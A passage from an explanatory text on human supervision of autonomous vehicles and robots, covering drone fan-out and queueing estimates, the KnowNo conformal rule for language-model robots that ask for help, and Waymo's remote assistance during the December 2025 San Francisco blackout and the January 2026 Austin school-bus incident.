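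Many participants wanted more control than the design gave them, and about a third wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves. Some routes that looked wrong to them may have been due to fuel or speed limits they had not considered, and Clare recommended that schedulers give reasons for their choices.

### How many vehicles can one person handle?

The usual estimate is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time a person can leave it alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. If the neglect time is N and the interaction time is I, one person can handle about

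N/I + 1 vehicles,

according to Cummings and Mitchell in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

Suppose each drone can fly alone for 120 seconds (the neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention (the interaction time). After helping the first drone, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough to help four others. The estimate is therefore 120/30 + 1 = 5 drones. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises the estimate to nine.

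This works only if each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. The operator is busy every second, so one intervention that takes 40 seconds instead of 30 delays all the others. Real vehicles also need help at irregular times, and sometimes two need it at the same time.

The table below uses queueing theory to show how much this matters. In this model, a drone needs help after 120 seconds on average, but the actual times vary randomly. The length of each intervention also varies, and the operator helps drones in the order they asked. The last two columns add 15 seconds to each intervention for the operator to work out what the drone is doing and why it needs help.

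| Drones | Operator busy, 30-second interventions | Average wait for help | Operator busy, 45-second interventions | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 6 seconds | 51% | 12 seconds |
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds | 70% | 29 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds | 83% | 52 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds | 92% | 80 seconds |

With five drones and 30-second interventions, each drone waits 37 seconds on average before the operator starts to help. If the operator should be busy no more than about 70% of the time, the limit drops from five drones to four. Adding the 15 seconds the operator needs to regain awareness of the situation reduces the limit to three. A drone that can hover safely loses only time by waiting, but one heading for a mast may hit it before the operator responds.

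The display affects those extra 15 seconds. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, describes many existing interfaces as splitting information between camera feeds, panels of readings and flat maps. Operators must combine these in their heads and work out which way each drone is facing before they can direct it.

Fan-out also treats each vehicle as a separate job. The MIT design partly avoided this by having the operator approve a single task list for the whole team, so adding a drone did not automatically add another plan to check. An extra drone could still add work, because a larger team finds more targets for the operator to identify. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) proposed a new model of fan-out and found it more accurate than the common models based on neglect time.

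### From three aircraft to a hundred robots

Ordinary US rules for small civilian drones are much stricter than any of these estimates. According to *GURU* (2026), one person may not fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Each flight therefore has its own pilot in command, which keeps accountability simple, but adding drones requires adding pilots.

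In some operations, one person now supervises many drones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review profile of a pilot at the delivery company Flytrex in Texas who watches up to ten drones at his busiest. He does not steer them, but he must be ready to take over. Flytrex requires him to hold a federal drone pilot's certificate and complete a several-week FAA-approved training course. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone took off, and he intervened to bring it back safely.

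Larger aircraft are at an earlier stage. NASA and the air-taxi developer Wisk simulated one ground operator supervising three autonomous aircraft on instrument routes around San Francisco Bay, according to Ryan (2026) in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. *GURU* cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person was able to supervise 100 robots of different kinds, although their workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

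These ratios are hard to compare because "supervising" covers different jobs. A delivery drone on a routine flight may need no help. If it could fly alone for ten minutes on average and then needed 20 seconds of attention, one pilot could supervise 31 drones by the fan-out measure, so a ratio of ten drones per pilot would look cautious.

That could change if a gust of wind affected all ten drones at once. If each needed 20 seconds of help, the last would wait three minutes. Fan-out doesn't account for this because it assumes requests for help are spread evenly over time, and even the queueing table leaves out shared causes such as weather or a failed radio link. Staff who assist driverless taxis have faced the same kind of sudden overload. A regulator approving one pilot for ten drones therefore needs to know how the drones will stay safe while they wait, as well as how busy the pilot is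 on an average day.

### What simulator studies cannot show

The MIT experiments are good evidence about how people divide their attention under time pressure, because the experimenters could change one feature and keep the rest of the mission similar. They are much weaker evidence about how safe a real operation would be.

In the trust experiment, sensors never missed a target or reported a false one, so participants never had to decide whether to believe them. In the experiment with adjustable goals, all the vehicles worked normally. The same software has controlled real small aircraft and ground vehicles, and *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* reports outdoor flight tests that let the researchers study the effects of vehicle failures and an uncertain environment. Real faults would probably shorten neglect times and lengthen interventions,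 so one person could manage fewer vehicles.

The participants were mostly young people at a university, and firing at the wrong target harmed no one. In the trust experiment, they earned $10 an hour, and the best performer received a $100 gift card. The five with military experience reported much lower trust in the scheduler afterwards than the other 43. Five people are too few to establish a difference, but professionals who answer for real losses may well treat automation differently from students.

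Some studies simplify the task even further. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people watch seven-second clips of a drone swarm and name the colour of the drone that disappears. The experiment measures how many moving objects a person can follow and whether the size of the previous swarm makes a difference. The researchers do not intend it to model a real drone failure, which software could often report automatically.

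The missions were also short and busy. In the 2012 study, operators who started with prompts every two minutes tended to shorten the interval, and Clare and colleagues thought boredom might be the reason. A delivery pilot could wait much longer than two minutes for something to do. Hart studied prolonged low workload with the same kind of mission in *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, including how operators coped with it. In fan-out calculations, quiet hours count as spare capacity for more drones, but an operator whose attention has drifted may need longer to understand the next emergency.

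## Robots that ask for help: a statistical rule for calling a person

In the MIT drone experiments, software prompted the operator at fixed intervals or when it found a better plan. A robot can instead call a person when it is unsure what to do, if it can reliably detect its uncertainty. This is difficult for robots that use language models to turn instructions into plans, because such models are often confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule called KnowNo that uses this unreliable confidence to decide whether the robot should act or ask. The designer can choose how often the robot should succeed.

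KnowNo's main example is a kitchen robot that is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The speaker hasn't said which one, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo fits the "machine asks" allocation, since the robot draws up a short list of actions and a person chooses from it.

### From a list of actions to a question

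For each decision, the robot goes through four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then proposes four different next actions. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The software labels the choices A to E and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The probability that the model assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that action.
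3. The software keeps every action whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right action or stops the robot if the list doesn't contain it.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for producing a set of answers that has a known chance of including the correct one. Before deployment, engineers collect N example situations and mark the correct action in each. The error score for an example is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct action, so a confidence of 0.9 gives an error score of 0.1. If the robot may fail in a share ε of its tasks, the engineers sort the error scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

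k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and a target of 85% success, k is 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the 85th smallest error score is 0.76, the threshold is 0.24. The robot might then treat the instruction about the bowl as follows (the confidences are invented).

| Possible action | Confidence | Kept? |
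|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | Yes |
| An option not listed here | 0.10 | No |
| Put the apple in the microwave | 0.07 | No |
| Put the plastic bowl in the drawer | 0.03 | No |

Two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the speaker had said "the plastic bowl", the first action might have had a confidence of 0.92, and the robot would have gone ahead.

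The 85% comes from an argument about ranks. If a new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the correct action meets the threshold. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model gives correct actions low confidence, which lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often. A stricter target has the same effect. If the 95th smallest error score were 0.92, a 95% target would lower the threshold to 0.08, and the robot would keep "an option not listed here" as well as the two bowls.

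KnowNo therefore combines design-time and run-time work. Engineers choose the target, collect the examples and fix the threshold before deployment, and the robot asks its questions during operation. The engineers need not have foreseen this particular counter, but their examples must come from the same mix of situations that the robot will meet, so the calibration set plays much the same role as an operational design domain.

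The design-time work is quick. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 examples in about an hour and a half for single decisions, and in about four hours for tasks with several steps. Answering the robot's requests for help takes more of people's time.

### How often the robots succeeded, and how often they asked

The main comparison was with Simple Set, a simpler rule that starts with the most likely action and adds others until their combined confidence reaches a chosen total. If the total is 0.85 and the leading action has a confidence of 0.78, Simple Set adds a second action, so the robot asks for help. Under KnowNo, with the threshold of 0.24 from the example above, the robot would act unless the second action also reached 0.24.

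Ren and colleagues tested both rules on real robots. One robot worked in an office kitchen, fetching items or putting them in drawers and bins. The other sorted toy food to suit a simulated person whose tastes it only partly knew, and had to make several decisions per task. The researchers adjusted Simple Set until it planned correctly as often as KnowNo in simulation, so the rules differed mainly in how much help the robots needed.

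| Test | Rule | Correct plan | Task completed | Decisions on which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Asking for help clearly improved results, and KnowNo reached the same planning success with a help rate 14 percentage points lower. But the robots still had little usable autonomy. The food-sorting robot needed help at least once in 92% of its 50 trials. The kitchen robot also completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out.

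Some of the questions were unavoidable. In simulated tests with coloured blocks and bowls, KnowNo asked for help with 18% of instructions that used unusual names for objects, 69% of those with a vague position such as "next to", and 79% of those with a vague number such as "a few". A better language model could work out that a "receptacle" is a bowl, but it cannot know which side of the bowl the speaker means.

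Ren and colleagues also tried the rule with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to pick the letters D and E whatever they stood for. KnowNo still met its 85% target for correct plans, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

### What the 85% does and does not promise

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo as limiting the risk of failure "without verifying individual actions". The limit applies to the average over all tasks, including those in which a person supplied the answer. Suppose a robot receives 100 instructions, asks for help with 80 and gets all 80 right, then acts alone on the other 20 and gets 5 right. It has met an 85% success target but failed on three-quarters of the tasks it did alone.

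Real results show the same problem in a less extreme form. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on 200 household tasks, some of them hazardous. KnowNo succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks, almost exactly the target. However, it asked for help on 51% of the tasks with clear instructions, and when it did not ask, it was overconfident or wrong 35% of the time. A success may also be luck. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a person asks the robot to put the soda in "the drawer", and there are two drawers. Because the language model is biased towards top drawers, the robot keeps only the top one as an option, which happens to be right.

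The guarantee also treats all mistakes alike, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or heats a metal bowl. In a test with only safety-critical tasks, Liang and colleagues found that 64% of KnowNo's lists contained a potentially unsafe action. A person will usually reject such an action, but a robot that can cause a fire still needs a monitor that blocks dangerous actions without waiting for a person.

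The size of the calibration set matters too. The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, and any particular set may be unrepresentative. With 99 examples, the true success rate has a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, so a robot with an 85% target might succeed only 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and calibrated to a stricter level to reduce this risk. With 400 examples, engineers have to aim for about 89% to be 99% sure of at least 85% success.

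Liang and colleagues reduced the needless questions by giving the language model solved examples to reason from. Their system stores each example with an explanation of why its valid actions are valid, and retrieves the examples most similar to the current task before the model assigns its confidences. With the same conformal rule and target, the robot asked needless questions in 6% of clear tasks, down from 51%, and errors when it was certain fell from 35% to 22%.

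They got their best results by dropping the conformal rule and letting the model state directly which actions were valid. Success rose to 96.5%, needless questions disappeared, and the model was wrong in only 4% of the decisions it was certain about. This version has no conformal guarantee, but seven failures in 200 tasks are good evidence of a success rate above 90% on similar tasks. That claim depends on much the same assumption as KnowNo's, that future tasks will resemble the sample. The conformal rule has the advantage of letting a designer set the target in advance and keep it when changing to a weaker model. If a well-tested model already does much better than the target, the rule may mostly add questions.

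### When the surroundings change

A robot calibrated in an office kitchen might move to a hospital ward, where people ask for different objects in different words. Its threshold would still be 0.24, but the guarantee of 85% success would no longer apply. *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies help requests by robots that use one model for vision, language and movement, notes that the guarantee formally holds only when the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution. The paper also tests changed conditions, including moved objects and objects the robot has never seen.

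A change in conditions after calibration sometimes pushes the success rate below the target. When Liang and colleagues gave KnowNo 100 unfamiliar scenes and instructions, it succeeded in 80% with GPT-3.5, below the 85% target, despite asking for help in 86%. With GPT-4 it succeeded in exactly 85% and asked for help in 61%. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) calibrated a planner on simulated rooms containing keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions in a miniature street with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The planner achieved 98.1% success against a target of 95%, but the types of mission were the same in both settings, so this was a fairly mild change. Engineers cannot tell from such results whether the next change will also be mild.

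The robot also gets little warning that its threshold has stopped working. It learns the correct action when it asks for help, but when it is confident and wrong, it doesn't ask and so isn't corrected. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) partly addresses this problem for robots that learn by imitating a person. The robot updates its uncertainty estimates during operation from occasional human feedback, and requests more feedback when the person's behaviour seems to have changed. This moves some of the calibration from design to operation, so anyone certifying the robot would have to approve the update method instead of a fixed threshold.

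### Plans with several steps

An 85% chance of success at each step is not enough for a long task. If the steps are independent, a three-step task succeeds only 0.85³ = 61% of the time. But the steps are usually not independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the argument about ranks no longer holds.

KnowNo solves both problems by calibrating on whole tasks. Each task's error score is the worst score among its steps. A threshold based on these scores keeps the correct action at every step in 85% of tasks. Because a single hard step determines the score for the whole task, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions.

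Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of these questions by using the threshold to train the language model. The software repeatedly recalculates the threshold during training. When both the correct action and a wrong one exceed it, the model receives a penalty that grows with its confidence in the wrong action. Their small model was at first so confident in wrong actions that it could meet the target only by listing all six possible actions, so it asked for help at every step.

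| Target | Steps needing help after ordinary training | With the added penalty | Missions with no help, ordinary training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76% | 92% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60% | 70% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41% | 50% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38% | 38% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the task, which cut requests from 100% of steps to 12.7% at the 95% target. The penalty reduced requests further, but this benefit almost disappeared at a 96% target. That is a weakness for safety-critical work, where a designer would want a much stricter target.

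### Recognising a task the robot cannot do

A robot can be uncertain for several reasons, and asking the user resolves only some of them. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) therefore replaces the single uncertainty score with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and conflicts of meaning. A robot may also understand the instruction but lack the skill to carry it out.

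In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) extended the conformal rule to cover this case. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements and uses a learned simulation to predict the result of each. One language model describes the results in words, and another judges which of them match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice. If only one movement passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several choices pass, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide the arm by remote control, then learns from the correction.

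On real tasks, people intervened less with the new method than with two older ones. When the arm placed a cup in a bin, the intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when disagreement among several copies of the control software triggered a request for help. For inserting a block into a hole, the rates were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26. The measure slightly favours the new method because it counts a spoken question as one step of intervention, however long the person takes to answer. After the arm has learned from corrections, its movements no longer match the calibration data, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate the system again, which means that each improvement in the robot's skill requires some new design-time work.

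Other researchers have studied how robots can assess their competence without conformal prediction. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a robot that could move competently through corridors but not laboratory rooms. The robot asked a person whether it was competent in a given place and applied the answer to similar places, so it did not have to ask about every corridor.

A robot can also report its confidence before it starts. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), participants took more control when the robot reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence. They had fewer task failures as a result. But according to the study, a report made in advance can become outdated during a longer task and lead a person to push the robot beyond its abilities.

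In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) addressed this with a robot that reassesses its confidence when its observations differ too much from its predictions. They tested it on a simulated delivery task. A pavement robot that did this could set off with high confidence, find a fence where its map showed clear pavement, and lower its confidence before reaching the ramp.

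### The person who answers

KnowNo's guarantee assumes the person always answers correctly, although people who assist driverless taxis have made mistakes in service. In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help on 67% of tasks. If the person answered 5% of those questions wrongly, success would fall by up to 3.4 percentage points. The conformal calculation does not account for these errors or for the time a question takes.

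Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They scored each outcome in units of one retry. A correct repair counts as 1, a wrong repair followed by the right one counts as 11, and a question counts as 3. The simulated person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time.

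If the robot's diagnosis is correct with probability p, acting on it costs 11 − 10p on average. Asking costs

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when p is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, since the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7 for acting. One that is right 80% of the time should act, since acting lowers the expected loss from 4.8 to 3. If a question were as bad as 10 retries, the robot should never ask.

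Six open language models that could also interpret images did not adjust their requests for help sensibly as the penalty for asking rose from 1 to 10, and three of them asked nearly every time. Their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. One model gave 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another gave 100. These were fairly small models, so the results may not hold for the strongest current ones. For now, Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on a robot's measured accuracy and the penalty for asking.

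Robots should resolve some questions with their own sensors instead of asking a person. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple program could identify the cause 99% of the time from the robot's force sensors but only 55% from its camera. Four of the six models diagnosed these failures better when they received the force readings as text, and supplying those readings would be less disruptive than interrupting someone.

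Accuracy also depended on how the person worded the answer. Two models reached 79% and 77% accuracy when the person used the exact words of the listed causes, but only 54% and 48% when the person spoke more naturally, for example by saying that the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers". KnowNo largely avoids this problem by having the person choose from the robot's list.

People may also be unwilling to help. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) estimates how likely its partner is to agree and uses that estimate to divide the work. In one trial, the estimate dropped to 5% after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

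None of these methods helps when the robot is confident but wrong and does not ask for help. A person who notices the mistake then needs a way to step in, such as the replanning button in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success and User Experience* (2026). But a button helps only if someone is watching, and a robot that asks for help is supposed to make constant watching unnecessary.

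## Waymo's remote assistants: the San Francisco blackout and the Austin school bus

Driverless taxis are a commercial use of robots that request help from people. When a Waymo car is unsure about a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person who answers or suggests a path but usually doesn't steer. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many cars to request help at once that the assistants fell behind. Three weeks later in Austin, Texas, a car stopped for a school bus and sent the right question, but drove past the bus after an assistant answered incorrectly.

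Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from seven companies' replies to letters that US Senator Edward Markey sent in February 2026. His office published the replies in one document. The first is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks.

### What happens when a car asks

Waymo's reply to Markey describes a process with four steps:

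1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do so even if it could confidently carry on.
2. Software passes the request to a free assistant who is certified to handle that type of question.
3. The assistant looks at the scene, then answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car uses the advice or rejects it, and the assistant returns to the pool to wait for another car's request.

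The exchange takes seconds on average. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem throughout, and Waymo says the car usually finds its own answer before the assistant replies. Assistants don't watch particular cars for signs of trouble or help them avoid collisions, which would require much faster reactions.

Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean, but others affect the driving. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists tasks that companies might give an assistant, including reading the hand gestures of someone directing traffic, deciding when it is the car's turn to cross a one-lane bridge, and deciding whether an object is a person.

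In an example from Motional, another robotaxi company, a car stops in a crowded pick-up area and sends a remote assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. Motional's assistants see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see inside the cabin. Assistants at the robotaxi company Zoox can also see the car's planned actions.

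This is the "machine asks" allocation, except that the machine can veto the person's plan. The newsletter Changing Lanes supports it, arguing that a well-designed system should recognise the limits of its competence and ask for human judgement instead of guessing or freezing. Koopman objects that assisting becomes hard to distinguish from driving once safety is at stake. An assistant who says that a shape in the road is a shadow may determine whether the car brakes, even without operating the brakes directly.

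### Who answers, and what the companies withheld

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A US-based Event Response Team handled the hardest cases, including collisions and calls with the police.

The companies' replies and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, allow a rough comparison. The delays are one-way signal times and exclude the time a person spends thinking.

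| Company | Where the assistants work | One-way delay | Can they drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool used only in training |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
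| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |

Markey's office objected that Waymo's overseas staff have slower connections, hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones, and add cybersecurity risks because their work may fall under foreign laws instead of US data-protection requirements. Waymo replied that it trains them on local US road rules, tests their English and recertifies every assistant twice a year.

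The objection about delay looks weak. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 1.7 m in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 m in 250, so the overseas connection adds about a metre. That could matter to someone steering, but it matters much less to someone answering a question for a stationary car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established an equivalent figure for remote assistance. A car can wait far longer than any of these delays for a person to become free.

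All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles request help. Waymo also withheld its internal policies and any list of incidents in which an assistant had contributed to a crash or near miss, calling them confidential business information. Motional said it had had no such incidents.

Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would be misleading, since its cars send them as an extra precaution and usually resolve the situation without help. That is fair, because a published count could make a cautious car look worse than a reckless one. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, which would separate needless requests from necessary ones. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of Waymo's usable autonomy depends on those 70 people.

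### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Traffic lights went dark, police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city asked residents to stay at home.

The cars were designed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in the service, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived at once and caused a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

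#### How the backlog could form

Waymo has not published its request rates, so this estimate assumes that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour that a person has to answer, and that each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 seconds of work per hour. An assistant can do 3,600 seconds of work in an hour, so the requests would occupy 25 assistants. At six requests per car per hour, the work would occupy 150.

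Seventy assistants can handle at most 2.8 questions per car per hour. Because all the cities share the same pool of assistants, an outage in one city could push demand to that limit if that city's cars send questions often enough.

| Assumed situation | Assistants needed |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 cars ask once an hour | 25 |
| 1,000 cars in one city ask six times an hour, the rest once | 67 |
| The same, but questions from that city take 45 seconds | 92 |
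| All 3,000 cars ask six times an hour | 150 |

The workload in the second row is already a problem. When 70 people have 67 people's worth of work, almost nobody is free to take a new question, so queues form whenever requests bunch together. The margin is even smaller if only some assistants are certified to answer a given type of question.

Once demand exceeds capacity, waits grow quickly. The 70 assistants can answer 140 questions a minute. If each car in the last row drives for ten minutes between questions and sends no new ones while it waits, the backlog would grow until about 1,530 cars, half the fleet, were waiting at any moment, for about 11 minutes each. The fan-out estimate for drone operators leaves out this kind of sudden overload.

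The order in which remote assistants answer requests also affects delays. Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, was struck in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are stuck in a lane and the front car was the last to ask for help, answering requests in the order they came in frees no car until the fifth answer. Smith suspected that companies had poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests, which could make delays much worse than the staff shortage alone would.

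Smith also suggested that the outage may have cut the cars' wireless connections, or that assistants may have replied but the cars rejected every suggestion. Waymo later published an account that supports the backlog explanation.

#### When waiting is not a safe backup

A car that stops in the middle of an intersection to request help from a remote assistant may delay an ambulance, so stopping is not the safe backup that run-time assurance requires.

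Smith ties this to the industry's standard scale of driving automation. Waymo classes its system as level 4, which means it must reach a safe state without a person's help. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith says the system is arguably better described as level 3, which still depends on a person to respond when it reaches its limits. On this view, the blackout raised doubts about what Waymo had certified as well as how many assistants it employed.

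Other companies describe ways to avoid an overload. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can call in more staff, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. But a truck can only pull off where there is room, and a blackout can fill a city's streets with stationary traffic.

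#### Giving the judgement back to the car

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions sent to its assistants rather than hire enough people for the worst day. In the example, that would mean adding 80 assistants to the usual 70, and most of the extra assistants would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo instead began sending the cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures.

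The update moved part of the uncertainty assessment from people to the machine. Whether this was wise depends on how often the assistants had refused requests. If they refused one request in 1,000, the check did little except add delay, unless that refusal prevented a serious crash. If they refused one in 20, Waymo has removed a useful safeguard. Waymo hasn't published the refusal rate, although it logs every exchange and should be able to calculate it.

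Later disruptions offer only indirect evidence about the remedy. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, 2026). In *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, Barmann (2026) reports that Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, blamed Waymo's cars for several obstructions. Barmann also points to the unexpectedly large crowds and the large number of private cars.

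The new outage information would have made little difference that night because the traffic lights were not the problem. It is unclear whether requests for help backed up again. Waymo had also promised better emergency procedures, but its fleet still became part of a citywide jam. In November, several cars stalled when heavy rain flooded some San Francisco streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

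A recall on 20 November 2026 bears more directly on the blackout. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that it covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Police directed traffic this way during the blackout. A car that treats a dark signal as a four-way stop must also notice an officer waving traffic through, because the officer's instructions override the rule. Eleven months after Waymo made its cars more decisive, they still had trouble with hand-directed traffic.

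In the freeway incidents, Waymo's cars were not cautious enough. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incursions in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

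Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, its second freeway halt in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Reports of the ban do not establish whether the cars requested remote help before entering the closure. If they didn't, the number of assistants on duty would have made no difference.

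### The Austin school bus

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times since the start of the school year when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December for a software update, but the illegal passing continued.

The best-documented one took place just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account:

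1. A school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus.
6. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
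7. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone. The weather was clear and it was daylight.

The car assessed its uncertainty well. It stopped when five human drivers did not, and it sent a query about the fact that mattered. The remote assistant then made a mistake, and the car replanned based on it. Without an assistant, the car might have stayed where it was until the arms folded back, though nobody can be sure.

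Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated images over a slow connection. The first explanation is unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan, and the licence dispute concerns staff in the Philippines. A slow connection also explains the error poorly, because the bus's signals were active before the assistant received the question and after the assistant answered, so an image a fraction of a second old should have shown the same thing. The remaining explanations are a misread image, a poor view, a confusing question or haste. The NTSB has not determined the cause.

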